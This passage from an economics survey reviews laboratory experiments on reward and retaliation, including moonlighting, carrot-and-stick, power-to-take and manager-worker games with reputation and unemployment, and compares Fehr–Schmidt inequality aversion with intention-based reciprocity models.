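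Employers in Berlin and Zurich also had reason to avoid very low offers. Raising the wage to 20 or 21 increased their earnings by more than the selfish prediction implied, because workers sometimes punished lower offers. By the last two rounds of the main treatments, employers made fewer offers below the selfish prediction and fewer above 50. Engelmann and Ortmann point out that an employer who pays a little more than the selfish prediction may be trying to avoid retaliation rather than hoping for gratitude.

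Neither experiment shows that workers want to punish more than they want to reward. In both, punishing cost the worker less than rewarding, and in Berlin and Zurich this difference was greatest at low wages, where workers had the most reason for resentment. A fair comparison would need a worker who can help or harm the employer at the same cost.

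## Games in which the follower can pay to reward or harm the leader

Economists can control the price of helping and harming more directly if they leave out wages and effort and let the follower raise or lower the leader's earnings, as in the moonlighting game. That game is still based on a story about employment, but the worker is the leader and the employer is the follower, the reverse of gift exchange.

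### The worker and the till

Abbink and colleagues imagined someone who works illegally on the side and has access to a till with money for materials. The employer is supposed to pay after the job. The worker can empty the till and disappear, do nothing, or work as hard as they choose. The employer can then pay in full, pay less or pay nothing. An employer who has lost the money can go to court, but both sides would suffer because both have broken the law.

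In the laboratory version, the players have only money to give and take:

- Each player starts with 12 talers, the experiment's currency.
- The leader takes up to 6 talers from the follower, passes up to 6 talers to the follower, or does neither. The experimenters triple whatever the leader passes.
- The follower sees this choice, then returns up to 18 talers, spends up to 6 talers to destroy three times as much of the leader's money, or does nothing.

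Any response costs the follower money, so a selfish follower does nothing. A selfish leader foresees this and takes 6 talers, which leaves the leader with 18 and the follower with 6. If the leader passes 6 instead, the pair has 36 talers in total rather than 24. If the follower then returns 12, both players end with 18, which is as much as the leader gets by taking 6 from a follower who does not respond.

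The follower's best reply is to neither reward nor harm the leader, so a careless follower can err in either direction. However much the leader took, the follower had at least as many ways to give the leader more money as to punish. A follower choosing at random would therefore appear kind at least as often as vengeful.

Each taler the follower spends can either give the leader one taler as a reward or take away three as a punishment. A follower who wants both players to end up with the same amount has to return twice what the leader passed, or spend as much as the leader took. If the leader passes the maximum of 6 talers, this costs the follower 12 talers. If the leader takes the maximum of 6, it costs only 6 but leaves both players with nothing.

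### What sixty pairs did at lunchtime

Abbink and colleagues recruited passing students at the University of Bonn on two consecutive days. Leaders sat in one building and followers in another, and pseudonyms hid their identities even from the experimenters. Each person played only once, so nobody could learn from experience or build a reputation. In 28 of the 60 pairs, the follower first proposed a non-binding contract describing what both players should do, which the leader could accept or reject.

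| Leader's choice | Pairs with a contract stage | Leader's average earnings | Pairs without one | Leader's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took money | 6 | 5.6 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Did neither | 1 | 12.0 | 5 | 12.0 |
| Passed money | 21 | 12.4 | 21 | 11.7 |

The table omits one pair in which the leader took 4 talers and the follower then handed over everything else. Abbink and colleagues excluded this follower from their analysis.

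Ten of the other eleven followers who lost money punished the leader, and the eleventh did nothing. Most of the ten punished until both players had about the same small amount. The more the leader had taken, the more the follower spent on punishment, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Nearly all the leaders who took money ended up with less than the 12 talers they had started with. Four leaders took the maximum, as predicted for selfish players, but followers punished all four, so no pair reached the predicted outcome.

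Followers were less consistent when leaders passed them money. Of the 23 who received the maximum, 7 kept all of it and 11 returned enough to leave both players with equal amounts. On average, leaders who passed money earned 12.05 talers, almost exactly what they would have had by doing nothing, while leaders who took money lost more than half of theirs.

Abbink and colleagues conclude that retribution is much more compelling than positive reciprocity. The groups they compare are small. Only 1 of 11 followers did nothing after the leader treated them badly, compared with 7 of 23 after the leader treated them well. If followers were equally likely to do nothing in both situations, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Counting the excluded follower narrows the gap slightly. Rewarding also cost more than punishing, so some followers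 who kept the money might have returned it if rewarding had been as cheap.

The evidence that followers punish is much stronger than the evidence that they punish more than they reward. Followers who lost more spent more on punishment, and the sums were not trivial. A taler was worth half a German mark, so a follower who lost 6 talers and then equalized the two players' earnings gave up another 3 marks, while a low-wage worker in Engelmann and Ortmann's Berlin sessions could punish the employer for a fraction of a mark.

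A public-goods experiment in which one player contributes before the other supports the same conclusion. Gächter and his coauthors attribute the contributions they observed to second movers who were willing to punish a free-riding first mover but unwilling to reward one who contributed.

### Promises that bound nobody

The contracts help explain why some followers kept the money. In 17 of the 28 proposals, the follower suggested that the leader pass money and promised to return enough to leave the two players equal. Three instead proposed that the leader take money and the follower then punish the leader, which Abbink and colleagues read as a threat.

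Leaders trusted followers who made a cooperative proposal, passing them 3.64 talers on average, compared with 2.06 when there was no contract stage. But the proposal did not make followers more reliable. Among followers who received the maximum, 4 of 13 kept everything after a contract stage, and 3 of 10 did so without one.

All four of these followers had proposed sharing at least equally, so they knew what the leader hoped for. Not knowing the custom may explain some of the Pittsburgh undergraduates' low effort, but it cannot excuse a follower who breaks a promise made a few minutes earlier.

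Even the punishments have more than one possible motive. Followers who reduced the leader's payoff to the level of their own may have been angry about the theft, or may have disliked having less than the leader. Inequality aversion would also explain why followers more readily tolerated a gap in their own favour, if people mind being behind more than being ahead. Separating the two motives requires control treatments in which the leader does not choose freely.

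### Reward and punishment at the same price

In *The Carrot or the Stick*, Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002) made rewarding and punishing equally expensive. The leader divided 240 cents and had to give the follower at least 40. In the version that allowed both responses, the follower could then pay to raise or lower the leader's earnings by 5 cents for each cent spent. Subjects kept the same role for ten rounds and met a new partner each round.

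If the leader offers the minimum of 40 cents and keeps 200, the follower can spend all 40 to destroy the leader's 200, leaving both with nothing. If the leader instead offers an even split of 120 cents each, the follower can spend 16 cents to raise the leader's payoff back to 200 and still have 104. With a grateful follower, the leader loses nothing by being fair, and the follower ends up with more than twice the minimum offer. A selfish follower would keep the 16 cents, so the prediction for selfish players is an offer of 40 cents and no response.

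Andreoni and colleagues compared four versions of this game, in which the follower could reward, punish, do both or do neither. Many followers paid to reward and many paid to punish. The possibility of reward alone had little influence on how much leaders offered, while the possibility of punishment alone had some. When followers had both powers, offers rose dramatically. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that reward and punishment are complements, in that each makes the other more effective.

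Rewards and punishments do not have to be substitutes. A leader who faces only punishment needs to offer just enough to avoid it, and loses money by offering more. A leader who faces only rewards can safely make a low offer, while a fair offer risks going unrewarded. When the follower can do both, a low offer is likely to lose money and a generous one may earn some, so the leader has a reason to offer more across the whole range of offers.

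Studies of employers who respond after seeing effort did not make this comparison. The employers' power to respond greatly changed effort in the three-stage game of 1997, where they could reward or punish, but not at Williams College, where they could only punish. The results of Andreoni and colleagues make it more likely that the lack of rewards explains at least part of that difference. However, their game has no wages or effort, and the follower rewards or punishes someone for how they divided a sum of money, not for their work.

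### When doing nothing becomes a message

Nikiforakis and Mitchell (2013), in *Mixing the Carrots with the Sticks*, report that in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, followers who could both reward and punish paid for fewer rewards than those who could only reward, but did not punish less than those who could only punish. Andreoni and colleagues attributed the drop in rewards to the higher offers, since an even split stands out less when most leaders are generous.

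That explanation is hard to check when subjects play many rounds, because their experience of earlier offers differs between versions. Nikiforakis and Mitchell therefore had 327 students in Melbourne play a game only once. One player divided 100 units with a second player, who made no decisions. A third player, with 65 units of their own, could pay to change the divider's earnings by 2 units for every unit spent. Some third players could only punish, some could only reward, and some could do either. They stated a response to every possible division before learning the actual one, so differences in offers could not distort the comparison.

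People who could both reward and punish paid for less punishment than those who could only punish, and for less reward than those who could only reward. Nikiforakis and Mitchell's explanation is that people with both options can express disapproval for free by withholding a reward, and approval by withholding a punishment. In a questionnaire, many subjects indicated that they used rewards and punishments to express approval and disapproval.

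If they are right, a game that allows only one kind of response overstates how much people will pay for it. In the standard gift-exchange game, workers can show appreciation only through extra effort. In Lisbon, workers rewarded employers far less often when they could also punish them. Lower wages explain part of that drop, but some workers may also have felt that not punishing the employer was enough of a reward.

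There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the Melbourne result. First, the person who responded had neither gained nor lost by the division, and someone with a personal grievance may not be satisfied with withholding a favour. In the game of Andreoni and colleagues, where the leader's offer affected the follower directly, punishment did not fall. Second, the Melbourne dividers gave no more when the third player had both powers, which seems to contradict the finding that reward and punishment reinforce each other, but they decided only once, whereas leaders in the ten-round game could find out how followers reacted and adjust their offers.

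### An excuse not to respond

Some followers may reward or punish only because they would be ashamed not to. Jason Dana and colleagues found this motive behind generosity in the dictator game, where one player divides money and the other has no say. Dictators chose between 5 dollars each and an unfair split of 6 dollars for themselves and 1 for the recipient. In the basic version, 26 per cent chose the unfair split. In another version, a computer chose at random if the dictator was too slow, and the recipient could not tell who had decided. A quarter of dictators let the computer choose, and 55 per cent of the rest chose the unfair split.

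van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2010), in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave followers the same excuse. Their 256 subjects in Frankfurt each played two games. The first was a trust game, in which a leader with 20 units could pass 10 or 20 of them. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the follower either returned enough to make both players equal or kept everything. The second was a simplified moonlighting game, in which each player had 40 units and the leader could take 10 or 20. The follower could spend 5 units to destroy 15 after the smaller theft, or 10 units to destroy 30 after the larger one.

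Half of the followers decided in the ordinary way. The others knew that a computer would choose at random if they were too slow, and that the leader would never find out whether the computer had chosen. It usually took over after about four seconds. A follower who wanted to keep the money without feeling responsible could wait and let the computer choose.

Hardly anyone waited, and the computer made only 2 of the 256 decisions in the version with the excuse. Followers returned money and punished about as often as in the version without it. With 64 followers in each version, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the dictator game, but it could have missed an effect half that size. Van der Weele and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is a more stable disposition than generosity toward a stranger who has done nothing.

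This conclusion is better supported for reward than for punishment. Followers who keep a trusting leader's money look bad, so they have a reason to want an excuse. Followers who would rather save the 5 or 10 units than punish a leader who took money hardly need a computer to blame, because not punishing does not look bad. The computer could also have given cover to followers who wanted to punish but feared looking vindictive. They did not use it either, perhaps because it would have punished only half the time.

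Because the same people played both games, van der Weele and colleagues could also test whether those who reward also punish. The rank correlation was only 0.15, and even that could be chance (p ≈ 0.08). In a large survey, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues had found an even lower correlation, 0.024, between people's answers about the two kinds of reciprocity. One choice per situation is a crude measure of character, so the true link may be stronger. Still, an experimenter who sees a worker reward an employer for good wages in a gift-exchange game learns very little about how that worker would treat a mean employer. People who only reward and people who also punish may be about equally common.

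### Earned money

In both moonlighting games, the players gave, took and destroyed money that the experimenters had just handed them. Economists call this house money, after gamblers who bet more freely with the casino's money than with their own. The source of the money affects generosity. Van der Weele and colleagues recount that giving almost disappeared when Todd Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn their money by answering quiz questions.

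Danková and Servátka (2014) study retaliation in *The House Money Effect and Negative Reciprocity*. The direction of the house money effect is harder to predict for retaliation. People who have worked for their money may be less willing to spend it on revenge, but they may also be angrier when someone takes it. A follower may also hesitate to destroy what the leader has worked for. An experiment with house money could therefore overstate or understate retaliation.

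In *Deterring Exploitation*, Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira (2024) avoided house money by making both players work. Their subjects, 328 students at the University of Osaka, counted the ones in strings of zeros and ones until they had earned 1,000 yen (roughly 6 to 9 dollars). Leaders who took money were therefore taking something the follower had worked for. Because everyone reached that sum, the effect of earning the money cannot be measured from this experiment.

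### Giving, taking and free retaliation

The students then played a version of the power-to-take game, which Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden introduced in 2002. The leader chooses what percentage of the follower's 1,000 yen to take. The follower can respond by destroying some or all of the money before the leader collects. If the leader takes 60 per cent and the follower destroys everything, the leader loses 600 yen and the follower loses the remaining 400. The higher the percentage the leader takes, the less the follower loses by destroying the money, and at 100 per cent the follower loses nothing.

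Drouvelis and colleagues changed two features of this game. In some treatments, the leader could give part of their own 1,000 yen to the follower instead of taking. In some treatments, the follower could destroy part of the leader's own 1,000 yen at no cost. The follower could not reward the leader in any treatment, so only the leader could choose between kindness and unkindness.

| Treatment | Leaders who took | Leaders who gave | Average share taken | Followers who destroyed money | Leader's average earnings | Follower's average earnings |
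|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 39 of 43 | not possible | 54% | 6 of 43 | 1,449 | 458 |
| Leader can give | 36 of 40 | 0 | 61% | 15 of 40 | 1,388 | 375 |
| Free retaliation | 34 of 41 | not possible | 59% | 30 of 41 | 951 | 406 |
| Both | 23 of 40 | 12 | 36% | 28 of 40 | 954 | 630 |

The average share taken, counting gifts as negative taking, was close to 60 per cent in the first three treatments. It fell below 40 per cent only when the leader could give and the follower could also retaliate for free. The difference is statistically clear when this treatment is compared with those that made only one of the two changes. The difference from the basic game is less certain, with a p-value of 0.073 in a rank test and 0.034 in a regression.

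Leaders who took money in the combined treatment took as much as those in the other treatments, an average of 68 per cent. The average across all leaders fell because fewer took anything and 12 gave instead, although their gifts averaged only about 11 per cent of their money. When leaders could give but followers could not retaliate for free, no leader gave.

Followers seem to have judged taking more harshly when the leader could have given. Without free retaliation, 15 of 40 followers destroyed their own money when the leader could give, compared with 6 of 43 when the leader could not. Destroying the money was negative reciprocity in the strict sense for every follower who still had something to lose. However, the total damage did not differ significantly between the two treatments, and leaders who could give also took somewhat more.

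Retaliation that costs the follower nothing is weaker evidence about motives. In the combined treatment, 28 followers destroyed money but only 23 leaders had taken any, so at least five of these followers were not responding to a theft. They may have resented a tiny gift, or they may have destroyed money because they could.

Drouvelis and colleagues argue that punishment deters exploitation only when it is credible and people regard the exploitation as wrong. The threat is credible when retaliation costs the follower nothing, and taking looks worse when the leader could have given instead. On this account, leaders in the combined treatment held back from taking because they expected followers to respond harshly.

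For a given amount of taking, followers did about as much damage to leaders who could have given as to leaders who could not. Leaders may have wrongly expected a difference, and Drouvelis and colleagues call for more direct study of beliefs and norms.

A further difficulty is that free retaliation destroys only the leader's original 1,000 yen, not the money taken from the follower. A leader who takes 30 per cent and suffers full retaliation is left with 300 yen. A leader who takes everything keeps at least 1,000 yen whatever the follower does, which is the most that a leader who takes nothing can end up with. In money terms, taking everything is therefore the best protection against free retaliation. Some leaders may have noticed this, since choices of exactly 0 and exactly 100 per cent were both more common when retaliation was free.

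This arithmetic helps explain why free retaliation alone did not reduce taking. It also makes the combined treatment more puzzling, because leaders had the same escape there, yet 12 of them gave money away instead. Either they overlooked it, or fear of losing money was not their only reason for not taking. A version in which followers could also destroy what the leader had taken would help distinguish between these explanations.

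## How unemployment and reputation change workers' responses

A worker who retaliates against an employer may lose the job, which is serious when other work is scarce, whereas a follower who punishes the leader in a moonlighting game gives up only some money. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues built the risk of unemployment into a laboratory game. They also made rewarding and punishing equally expensive, so the two can be compared fairly, which was not possible in the experiments in Lisbon, Berlin and Zurich.

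### Three managers and five workers

A manager chooses to be kind, neutral or unkind to a worker. The worker then rewards the manager, punishes the manager or does nothing. Each player's earnings are the sum of what the two choices bring:

| Choice | Manager's points | Worker's points |
|---|---|---|
| Manager is kind | −10 | +15 |
| Manager is neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Manager is unkind | +15 | −15 |
| Worker rewards | +20 | −5 |
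| Worker does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Worker punishes | −20 | −5 |

If the manager is kind and the worker rewards this, each ends up with 10 points. If both are selfish, the manager is unkind and the worker does nothing, which leaves the manager with 15 points and the worker with −15. As in the moonlighting game, a careless worker can mistakenly reward or punish the manager.

Each group has three managers and five workers. In each round, the managers take turns picking a worker in random order. The two workers left over lose 25 points. A worker who gets an unkind manager and pays to punish that manager loses only 20, so any job is better than none. At the end of the round, everyone sees what each pair did, listed by the players' identity numbers. The game lasts 11 rounds, but the players do not know this, so they have no reason to treat any round as the last.

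In the reputation treatment, workers kept the same number throughout, so a manager deciding whether to rehire worker 4 could look up that worker's past behaviour. In the one-shot treatment, the experimenters reshuffled the workers' numbers every round, so managers could not trace anyone's past behaviour.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues ran the experiment in 2009 with 144 students at George Mason University. The instructions called the players "Reds" and "Blues" and did not mention kindness or punishment. Ten points were worth a dollar, so a worker paid 50 cents to cost a manager two dollars.

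### How workers responded

| Worker's response | One-shot treatment | Reputation treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *After an unkind act* | *216 cases* | *99 cases* |
| Punished | 53% | 34% |
| Did nothing | 37% | 51% |
| Rewarded | 10% | 15% |
| *After a kind act* | *144 cases* | *83 cases* |
| Punished | 3% | 1% |
| Did nothing | 46% | 14% |
| Rewarded | 51% | 84% |

Workers punished unkindness about as often as they rewarded kindness when managers could not trace them. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues had expected punishment to be more common, as Theo Offerman had found in 2002, but the difference of two percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.73). When workers had a reputation to protect, they rewarded kindness far more often than they punished unkindness.

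The gap between 84 and 34 per cent in the reputation treatment remains significant even in a very cautious test that reduces each of the six groups to two averages. The change in the balance between reward and punishment between treatments is also significant. The fall in punishment from 53 to 34 per cent is not significant once the analysis accounts for each person making several decisions, so Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute the change mainly to more frequent rewards. However, the reputation treatment had only six groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real fall in punishment, and the fall was large in the last six rounds.

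Managers benefited from the change whatever they did. The response rates imply these average earnings per round:

| Manager's choice | One-shot treatment | Reputation treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unkind | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Neutral | −1.8 | 1.4 |
| Kind | −0.4 | 6.6 |

Kindness lost money in the one-shot treatment and made money in the reputation treatment, but unkindness was the most profitable choice in both. Managers were unkind in 55 per cent of cases in the one-shot treatment and 51 per cent in the reputation treatment.

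Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that joint earnings rose from 14 to 40 per cent of the maximum. The response rates in their table also imply a large rise, but from about −12 to about 21 per cent.

### The same feelings, different incentives

Workers might have punished less because unkindness bothered them less when they had a reputation. To check this, the experimenters asked workers in some sessions how they felt about the manager's choice, on a scale from −2 (very unhappy) to +2 (very happy). Only workers saw the question. After an unkind act, the average answer was −1.6 in the one-shot treatment and −1.4 in the reputation treatment. After a kind act, the averages were 1.7 and 1.8, respectively. Neither difference is significant in an analysis that accounts for repeated answers by the same person.

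The scale is crude, and a worker who is already "very unhappy" cannot report being angrier. But workers who gave the same answer also behaved differently across treatments. Among those who were very unhappy about an unkind act, 3 per cent rewarded the manager anyway in the one-shot treatment, compared with 17 per cent in the reputation treatment.

The effect of a response on the worker's chances of being hired again did change. The figures below are for the reputation treatment, in which each worker would have had a 60 per cent chance of being hired again if managers had picked workers at random.

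| Worker's response | Hired again after an unkind act | Hired again after a kind act |
|---|---|---|
| Punished | 37% | 0% |
| Did nothing | 61% | 58% |
| Rewarded | 61% | 91% |

In the one-shot treatment, where managers could not recognise workers, a worker's behaviour made no detectable difference to rehiring.

In the reputation treatment, a worker with a job was on average about 24 points better off than one without, before paying for any response. Rewarding a kind manager raised the chance of being hired again by 33 percentage points, which was worth about 8 points in the next round alone. The reward cost 5 points, so a completely selfish worker would have profited from it. Punishing an unkind manager lowered that chance by 24 percentage points, which raised the cost of punishment from 5 points to nearly 11.

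This calculation is rough because only about a dozen workers did nothing after a kind act, which makes the 58 per cent imprecise. The incentives also do not explain everything workers did. Workers who rewarded an unkind manager were no more likely to be rehired than those who did nothing, so the resentful workers who paid for such rewards seem to have wasted their money. They may have overestimated how much managers valued loyalty.

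### When a reward is an investment

A worker who rewards an employer to secure the next job is not reciprocating in the strict sense. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) call responses to past kindness intrinsic and responses that aim at future benefits instrumental. In their experiment, pairs of players met repeatedly, and each player could accept a loss to benefit the other. Most of these sacrifices were consistent with the instrumental explanation.

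Al-Ubaydli and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word reciprocity for responses motivated by either gratitude or self-interest. The 84 per cent of kind acts that workers rewarded therefore reflects an unknown mixture of the two motives. The one-shot figure of 51 per cent is a better guide to gratitude, but the reputation treatment may also have changed how grateful people were, and comparing the two figures does not isolate that effect.

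An earlier version of the article, *Toward an understanding of the relative strengths of positive and negative reciprocity* (2010), presented the result as a case of good being stronger than bad, a reversal that Baumeister and colleagues had looked for but not found. The published article drops this claim and says only that positive reciprocity becomes much more frequent than negative. This is easier to defend, since workers who reward kindness to keep a job are not necessarily more moved by kindness than by unkindness.

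Workers could have had a selfish motive for punishing even in the one-shot treatment, because managers kept their numbers in both treatments. A worker who punished manager 2 had a one in five chance of working for manager 2 again in the next round, and might have hoped to change that manager's behaviour. Some of the punishment, which occurred in 53 per cent of cases, could therefore also have been an investment, although other workers would have received most of the benefit.

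### Repeated dealings without unemployment

Reputation can matter even when nobody is out of work. *Reputation and Reciprocity* (Gächter and Falk, 2002) compared 60 students in Vienna who met a new partner in each of ten rounds with 56 who kept the same partner throughout. The experiment used the usual gift-exchange payoffs and equal numbers of employers and workers.

Wages were similar in fixed pairs and among strangers, but workers in fixed pairs gave more effort. A wage 10 units higher was associated with 0.11 more effort in fixed pairs and 0.07 more among strangers. In the last round, when employers could no longer respond, effort in fixed pairs fell sharply, to about the level among strangers.

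Gächter and Falk used this last round to separate gratitude from self-interest. They classed workers in fixed pairs as reciprocal if their effort had risen reliably with the wage and they still gave more than the minimum in the last round. Workers whose effort had risen with the wage but who chose the minimum in the last round were classed as imitators, who had apparently reciprocated only while it benefited them. Of the 25 workers they could classify, 12 were reciprocal and 5 were imitators. Among strangers, a similar share were reciprocal (16 of 30), so repeated dealing seems to have left genuine reciprocity unchanged while giving some selfish workers a reason to imitate it. The number of imitators is small and may be too high, since a reciprocal worker who received a poor final wage might also have chosen the minimum.

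Repetition had a much larger effect in the St. Gallen experiments. But workers risk little by having a bad reputation if employers ignore it. In a version of the game with students in Ghana, Davies and Fafchamps found that employers kept offering high wages to workers who had given little effort. Showing a worker's record to all the employers in the market did not raise effort.

### Unemployment without reputation

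Unemployment might also affect workers' responses without the threat of dismissal, by changing what a good wage means to them. An employer who pays well when jobs are scarce looks generous, whereas one who has to compete for workers may have little choice. Brandts and Charness (2000, *Do Market Conditions Affect Preferences?*) tested this in Barcelona with eight sessions of 20 people. Four sessions had 12 workers and 8 employers, and the other four had the reverse. Wages and effort both ran from 0 to 10, and each unit cost the giver 1 and brought the other player 5. Employers could not identify workers, so nobody could build a reputation.

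The average wage was 7.45 when workers were in surplus and 7.35 when employers were. Effort rose with the wage in both markets and did not differ significantly between them. Brandts and Charness calculate that they would have needed at least five more sessions, all with results in the same direction, for a standard test to find a difference. Effort rose somewhat more steeply with the wage when employers were in surplus, but the test behind this result wrongly treats decisions in the same session as unrelated. In the published version, *Do Labour Market Conditions Affect Gift Exchange?* (2004), Brandts and Charness again found no strong effect of competition, but they found some evidence that a minimum wage lowered productivity.

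Competition seems to matter more when employers can recognise workers. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, varied both conditions in Zurich, with either ten workers and seven firms or seven workers and ten firms. Workers could choose effort levels from 1 to 10.

| Market | Identities | Average wage | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of workers | New every round | 24.3 | 3.3 |
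| Surplus of workers | Lasting | 40.1 | 6.9 |
| Surplus of firms | New every round | 41.6 | 4.9 |
| Surplus of firms | Lasting | 54.2 | 6.7 |

Lasting identities raised effort by 3.6 steps when jobs were scarce and by 1.8 when workers were scarce. When identities changed every round, effort responded to wages about equally in both markets, which agrees with the Barcelona result. When identities lasted, a wage 10 units higher went with about 1.4 more steps of effort if jobs were scarce, compared with 1.0 if workers were scarce. Workers accepted 98 per cent of offers to stay with the same firm when jobs were scarce, compared with 72 per cent when workers were scarce.

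However, high effort did not require unemployment. Firms that had to compete for workers paid higher wages, and workers responded with more effort, so when participants had lasting identities, average effort was almost the same in markets with and without unemployment.

### Calm on the surface

The gift-exchange experiments in Vienna, Barcelona and Zurich could show only how reputation and competition affect reward. The evidence that workers hold back from retaliation comes from Al-Ubaydli and colleagues. Workers in their reputation treatment left about two thirds of unkind acts unpunished, although they were nearly as unhappy about them as workers in the one-shot treatment. Their behaviour alone might have suggested that most of them did not mind.

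Workers in a calm workplace may therefore still want to retaliate but fear losing their jobs or what a future employer will hear about them. It is less clear how often fear is the reason. If the fall from 53 to 34 per cent is taken at face value, reputation prevented about a third of the punishment, but this half of the result is less secure. Some unhappy workers also don't want revenge. In the one-shot treatment, workers did nothing after 37 per cent of unkind acts, even though managers could not have held a punishment against them later.

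Managers can easily mistake such restraint for acceptance. Being unkind earned them almost twice as much in the reputation treatment as in the one-shot treatment, which might have encouraged this mistake. The workers did report their displeasure when asked privately on their own screens, so a confidential survey may reveal resentment that employees are careful not to act on.

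## Whether followers respond to intentions or to unequal payoffs

In the game of Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, as in the moonlighting game, a follower who pays to punish may be responding to the leader's intention or to having less money than the leader. Rewards are ambiguous in the same way, because a kind leader usually ends up with less than the follower.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, point out that politicians and business leaders often insist there is no alternative to an unpopular decision. A credible claim of this kind will reduce opposition if people respond to intentions, but not if they respond only to what they have lost.

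### A dislike of unequal payoffs

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known model of inequality aversion in 1999. If a player earns S and the other player earns B, the first player's utility is

U = S − α × max(B − S, 0) − β × max(S − B, 0)

The parameter α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much the player minds being ahead. Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1, and that people mind being ahead no more than being behind, so β is at most α. For a selfish player, α and β are both zero.

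The manager-worker payoffs show what the model implies. Suppose the two players start a round with equal balances.

| What happens | Manager | Worker | Worker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager is unkind, worker does nothing | 15 | −15 | −15 − 30α |
| Manager is unkind, worker punishes | −5 | −20 | −20 − 15α |
| Manager is kind, worker does nothing | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25β |
| Manager is kind, worker rewards | 10 | 10 | 10 |

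Punishing an unkind manager costs the worker 5 points and narrows the gap from 30 to 15. Punishing is worthwhile if 15α is greater than 5, so α must be above 1/3. Rewarding a kind manager also costs 5 points, but it closes a gap of 25 completely, so β only has to be above 1/5.

Workers whom managers could not trace punished 53 per cent of unkind acts and rewarded 51 per cent of kind ones. The model can reproduce both figures without any assumption about the manager's motives if about half of the workers have an α above 1/3 and about half have a β above 1/5.

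Inequality aversion also fits much of the behavior in the moonlighting game in Bonn. Each taler a follower spent on reward or punishment narrowed the gap between the players by two. The theory therefore predicts that a follower whose α or β is above 1/2 will keep spending until payoffs are equal, and that a follower below 1/2 will spend nothing. Most of the followers who punished stopped near equality, as did 11 of the 23 who had received the maximum.

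### Kindness as a matter of belief

Matthew Rabin proposed a different kind of model in 1993, in which people care about what others meant to do to them. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger later adapted it to games in which players move in turn. In their version, a worker's utility is

U = own earnings + r × k × λ

Here λ is the manager's kindness to the worker, k is the worker's kindness to the manager, and r is the weight the worker puts on reciprocity. The worker judges the manager's kindness by comparing the payoff they believe the manager expected to give them with a reference payoff, which is halfway between the most and the least the manager could have given without wasting money. The worker's own kindness is measured in the same way. If k and λ have the same sign, their product is positive, so the worker gains utility by answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness.

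Suppose a worker believes that the manager expected no response. The manager could have given the worker 15, 0 or −15, so the reference payoff is 0 and giving −15 has a kindness of −15. The worker can now leave the manager with 35 by rewarding, 15 by doing nothing or −5 by punishing. Punishing leaves both players with less than doing nothing would, so it doesn't count towards the reference payoff, which is 25, halfway between 35 and 15. Doing nothing then has a kindness of −10 and punishing has a kindness of −30. The worker punishes if r × 20 × 15 is greater than the cost of 5, so r must be above 1/60.

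The same calculation for a kind act gives the same threshold. A worker who cares enough about intentions to punish in this game also cares enough to reward, which again fits the nearly equal rates of punishment and reward. The one-shot results therefore do not distinguish between the two theories. But if a computer had chosen for the manager, an inequality-averse worker would respond as before, while a worker who cares only about intentions would neither punish nor reward.

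Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher combined the two ideas in a model where followers compare their own payoff with the leader's to judge kindness, but also consider whether the leader intended the difference. Followers may then respond to a gap that nobody chose, though less strongly than to one the leader intended.

### Why a selfish employer's wage may not count as kind

Kindness is harder to define when it is profitable. Suppose the manager expects workers to reward kindness and punish unkindness. Being kind would then leave each player with 10 points, being neutral would leave each with 0, and being unkind would leave the manager with −5 and the worker with −20. A manager who cares only about money would choose to be kind. But this choice is also the best for the worker, and any other would leave both players with less. The reference payoff is therefore 10, which is what the worker gets,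 so the manager's kindness is zero. The worker has no reason to spend 5 points on a reward, so the manager's expectation was wrong.

Netzer and Schmutzler (2013), in *Explaining Gift-Exchange*, prove that a worker who responds to intentions never repays a selfish firm's wage with a gift. The firm picks the wage that earns it the most, given how the worker will react. Any other efficient outcome would earn the firm less, so it would have to give the worker more. The worker therefore receives the smallest payoff of any efficient outcome, which must be below a reference payoff inside the range of efficient payoffs. The worker regards the wage as unkind, or at best neutral if the two players' interests coincide. In a simple gift-exchange game, the firm pays nothing and the worker gives no effort, just as if both were selfish.

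Reciprocity still affects the outcome, but through the threat of punishment. If r is 1/50 in the manager-worker game, there is an equilibrium in which the manager stays neutral because the worker would punish an unkind act, and the worker does nothing. The manager then earns 0, compared with 15 when facing a selfish worker.

In Netzer and Schmutzler's example, a firm pays a bonus only if a project succeeds. The worker's effort, from 0 to 1, is the probability of success, and an effort of *e* costs the worker *e*². If success is worth 4 to the firm, a bonus of 2 is enough to make a selfish worker give full effort. A sufficiently reciprocal worker may give no effort unless the bonus is higher than 2. The firm pays the higher bonus to avoid this punishment, and the worker gives full effort. The outcome looks like gift exchange, but the worker still considers the bonus unkind, and the firm earns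 less than it would with a selfish worker. Netzer and Schmutzler conclude that a profit-maximizing employer should try to hire altruists and avoid people who care about intentions.

Their result depends on some strong assumptions. The firm cares only about profit, and the worker knows this. The worker cares about intentions but not about inequality itself. The reference payoff must also lie strictly inside the range of efficient outcomes, given how the worker will actually react. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger define efficiency more loosely, so that a low wage counts as efficient if it would have been so with some other worker. This lowers the reference payoff, so a wage can be both profitable and kind. Other economists treat any wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere as a gift.

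High wages were profitable in three of the four Vienna sessions, yet workers still repaid them. Either one of the assumptions fails in the laboratory, or the workers misjudged why employers were paying well. Netzer and Schmutzler favour the first explanation, because the "firms" in these experiments are students like the workers and may care about treating them well, whereas a real company may not. Gary Charness had conjectured in 2004 that employees might stop seeing high wages as kind once they realize that such wages benefit the employer.

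### Taking the choice away from the leader

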